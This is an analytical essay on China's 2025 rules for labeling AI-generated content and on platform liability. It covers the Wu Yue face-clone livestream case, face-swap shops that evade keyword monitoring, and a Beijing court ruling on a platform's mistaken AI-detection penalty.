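The CAC and three other agencies issued rules on labeling AI content in March 2025, effective September 1. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces them in full. A label can be a visible notice or a hidden mark in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. The company whose tool makes a realistic video must normally add both. The hidden mark identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the company's name or code and a number for the item. A user who accepts the duty to label the content can ask for a copy without the visible notice, and the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

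Under Article 6, the platform carrying the content first checks the metadata for a hidden mark. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares the content to be AI-generated, it must tell viewers that it may be. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it must label the content as "suspected" AI-generated content. The platform must also remind users to declare AI content and give them a way to do it. Article 6 does not require the platform to take the content down.

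The declaration depends on the uploader's honesty, and a fraudster can answer falsely even when it is compulsory. 经济日报's *识别AI仿冒平台需担起责任* (2026), a commentary in the state-owned Economic Daily, tested the posting process on Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and other apps and found that uploaders chose whether to declare anything. Short-video platforms introduced a compulsory AI tag on June 14, 2026, according to 中金在线's *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026).

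Metadata is easy to lose, since recording a video off a screen creates a new file without the original metadata. Jiang Weichao and Liang Jun, in *AI造谣“产业化”呼唤治理手段“系统化”* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, describe suppliers selling plug-ins for removing watermarks and imitating voices. The labeling rules forbid supplying tools for maliciously removing labels, but this probably does little to stop sellers who already work in secret.

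That leaves detection, but according to the Economic Daily commentary, algorithms miss many fakes once someone has added filters and compressed the video several times, and a livestream seller may have made sales before the algorithm produces a result. Human reviewers are not a reliable backup. *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people told AI images from real ones with about 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

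AI-generated content may mislead viewers even when it is correctly labeled. In the autumn of 2026, short-video apps filled with clips of AI-generated boys, all poor and all called Xiao Hai (小海), who wept about their childhoods and sold goods. Older viewers bought the goods out of pity, and some traveled alone by train to visit the boys. Zhang Limei (张立美) points out in *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026), a Workers' Daily commentary, that the accounts had labeled the clips as the rules required. But the text was small, and the people the clips were aimed at often missed it or did not know what it meant.

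On September 30, 2026, the CAC began a two-month campaign against fake personas in short videos. It targets accounts that pose as vulnerable people or use AI to impersonate others, including celebrities in fake endorsements. Platforms are not allowed to relax their checks on a video just because it has an AI label.

### Wu Yue's face and voice

Eighteen days into the campaign, at about 3 a.m. on October 18, the actress Wu Yue (吴越) wrote on Weibo that an account called 花姐美肤日记 (roughly "Sister Hua's Skincare Diary") had cloned her face and voice to sell skincare products. The account's video ended with an imitation of Deng Yaping, an Olympic table tennis champion, promoting the same product. The video carried the notice "contains AI-generated content".

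According to Wu's screenshots, cited by 央视新闻, the account's livestream had sold 6,732 units in the previous 30 days, and the product had sold 16,492 units in total, for an estimated 1.3 million yuan or more. The figures do not show how many buyers had seen the fake. Wu had first complained to the platform, but went public because the process was too slow. The platform removed the video soon after her post and permanently banned the account within a week. Wu said she would take legal action. A week after her post, it was still not publicly known who ran the account.

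Zhu does not appear to have commented on the case, so what follows applies the general rules to the reported facts.

Wu's claim under notice-and-takedown covers only the harm after the platform should have acted, so it depends heavily on when she complained. The 央视新闻 report does not give that date. The livestream was selling about 220 units a day, worth nearly 18,000 yuan at the product's average price. Those sales matter because Article 1182 of the Civil Code allows a court to base damages on what the infringer gained. If the platform acted on a proper notice five days late, it could share liability for Wu's losses from about 1,100 more sales.

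The platform should not have needed long to act. Nobody can tell from a video whether Wu agreed to appear in it, and she cannot easily prove that she didn't. But a seller with a contract can produce it in minutes, so the platform could have asked for one and suspended the video until it arrived. Instead, victims often have to supply the proof. The actress Wen Zhengrong (温峥嵘), whose imitators kept coming back after she posted a warning in April 2025, said it had become hard to prove "that I am me".

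Asking for a contract won't settle every case. In March 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in the case of Yang, a livestream seller who had left a studio and told it to stop using Yang's face and voice, but an account kept using both in AI livestreams. The court held the account's operator and Yang's former employer jointly liable, according to 北京日报's *遇AI“换脸”带货，消费者能否索赔* (2026), an article from Beijing's Chaoyang District People's Court. A platform that saw only Yang's old agreement might reasonably have thought the livestreams were lawful.

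Wu's better argument may be that the platform should have known about the infringement before she complained. According to the Economic Daily commentary, a famous face combined with a shopping link and an exaggerated sales pitch is easy to recognize. The same account had already imitated Deng and the Olympic diver Guo Jingjing, and judges consider earlier infringements by the same user, among other factors. The AI notice also counts against the platform. It showed that something in an advertisement with a famous face was synthetic, and the platform could have found out what by asking the seller. The notice alone proves little, since it could refer to subtitles or special effects, and a celebrity can license an AI double. But it is a reason to check the video before allowing it to be used for sales.

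Zhu's 2019 argument that recommendation systems show an ability to distinguish content is somewhat stronger here than for defamation. Technicians at an AI company in Beijing told CCTV News that they use automated recognition and human review to limit requests for celebrity likenesses. If that company can recognize a famous face, a large video platform probably can too, at least in videos that carry a shopping link.

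Judges are wary of taking this too far. At the July 2026 panel covered by 每日经济新闻, Wang Yanjie (王彦杰) of the Beijing Internet Court said that courts could not decide face-swap cases by simply applying the old safe harbor rules. But the three judges and court officials on the panel agreed that the opacity of algorithms should not expose platforms to unlimited joint liability. Liability should depend on control and fault. That seems right for a single convincing fake from a new account, but it gives less protection to a platform that let the same account imitate one champion after another.

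Platforms have legal duties beyond notice-and-takedown, although the broadcaster's report describes it as all they currently need to follow. Article 1197 covers what a platform should have known, and rules on livestream selling took effect on February 1, 2026. According to the Chaoyang article, these rules require platforms to take effective measures to prevent and deal with AI impersonation in commercial promotion, even if no victim has complained.

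If the platform bore main responsibility, it should therefore have acted well before October 18, by finding out who ran the account, looking for impersonation and stopping the sales when it found any. The ban stopped this account, but the same people could open another. In 2016, Zhu demanded that search companies check paying customers before displaying them. If he extended this to video sales, platforms would have to check that a celebrity had given permission before the shopping link went live.

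### The uploader, the seller and the toolmaker

The Chaoyang article argues that labeling AI-generated content is not a sufficient defense. Labeling is an administrative duty and shows only that the uploader did not hide the use of AI. It does not substitute for the celebrity's consent or make a false advertisement true. Fine print in a corner also fails to meet the legal requirement for a prominent label, which can make the uploader's position worse.

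The uploader bears the main liability to both the celebrity and the buyers. The merchant who supplied the goods is responsible for the truth of the advertising. Buyers who prove fraud can claim a refund plus compensation of three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. Wu's imitator charged about 80 yuan on average, so a buyer could recover the 500 yuan minimum, more than six times the price, on top of the refund. Few people will sue over a sum like that, particularly if they cannot find the seller. The platform is easier to find, and the E-Commerce Law makes it jointly liable to buyers under much the same "should have known" test as Article 1197.

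The rules of China's main video models forbid unauthorized videos of real public figures, but small shops sell them. 央视新闻 found in November 2026 that searching for "AI face-swap" on a shopping platform returned nothing, while "video production" brought up many shops. Staff refused to make a face-swap when asked in the chat window, but then moved the conversation to WeChat or the telephone and agreed to do it for about 100 yuan, even after the reporter admitted having no permission from the celebrity. One shop said it would take no responsibility for any infringement.

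Song Shuo (宋烁), an associate professor at Zhu's university, explained that shops do this because platforms use keyword blacklists to monitor chats. The blacklists work mostly by moving deals to where the platforms can't see them. The shopping platform could place test orders to learn what the reporter learned, which would be fair to expect now that the practice is public.

### Rumors and mistaken detection

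Labels do less against rumors, because they show how a post was made, not whether it is true. Copying a text and pasting it elsewhere also leaves the file's metadata behind. On March 10, 2025, a user named Xu had an app's AI function write a story that a top celebrity had lost a fortune gambling overseas. Many readers took it to be about the singer Jay Chou, and the police detained Xu for eight days. Jiang and Liang report that some groups and individuals now generate thousands of false items a day and earn money from traffic, paid denials and extortion. Jiang and Liang want platforms to share blacklists, so that an account that breaks the rules on one service cannot post on any of them.

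A shared blacklist would also spread every mistake. In November 2026 the Beijing Internet Court published a case, *平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务*, in which a platform hid a user's written answer and barred the user, named Tang, from posting for a day because it classed the answer as unlabeled AI content. Tang denied using AI and appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract. The platform said software had flagged the answer and a human reviewer had confirmed the finding, but it refused to explain how, citing trade secrets.

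The court accepted that the contract allowed the platform to check for AI content and act on what it found, but required a reasonable basis for the finding. Tang had written the answer on the spot, so it made no sense to demand drafts or source files. Only the platform controlled the algorithm and its results, so it had to produce evidence or an explanation. It produced neither, and the court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The ruling rested on that failure, so it does not establish how accurate the platform's detector was.

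Yang and colleagues warn that detectors can flag human writing that resembles AI text and miss AI text that a person has edited. They consider the results too uncertain for courts to rely on yet. Even a low error rate can affect many people. In a hypothetical case, users post a million answers of their own and 100,000 unlabeled AI answers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the human answers and catches 70% of the AI answers would flag 80,000 in total. Of these, 10,000 would be human, so one in eight penalties would fall on a user who had done nothing wrong.

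Under Article 6, the platform could have taken the milder step of leaving Tang's answer up with a "suspected" AI notice. 央视新闻, reporting the case, said that platforms may lawfully restrict or remove unlabeled AI content, so hiding a post is not always excessive. But a mistaken notice does less damage than a hidden post and a ban, and the platform has little reason to hurry when a text harms nobody. It has more reason to act quickly on an advertisement with a cloned face, because buyers lose money while it stays up and the seller can settle the question with a document.

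Zhu does not seem to have addressed removal caused by a detector's mistake. The platform's case for secrecy has some merit, because a full account of the detector would help people evade it. But the court asked the platform only to explain, in terms users can understand, how the algorithm works and how they can correct a mistake. A platform could probably do this without publishing its code, by showing Tang the passages that triggered the finding and the detector's known error rate.
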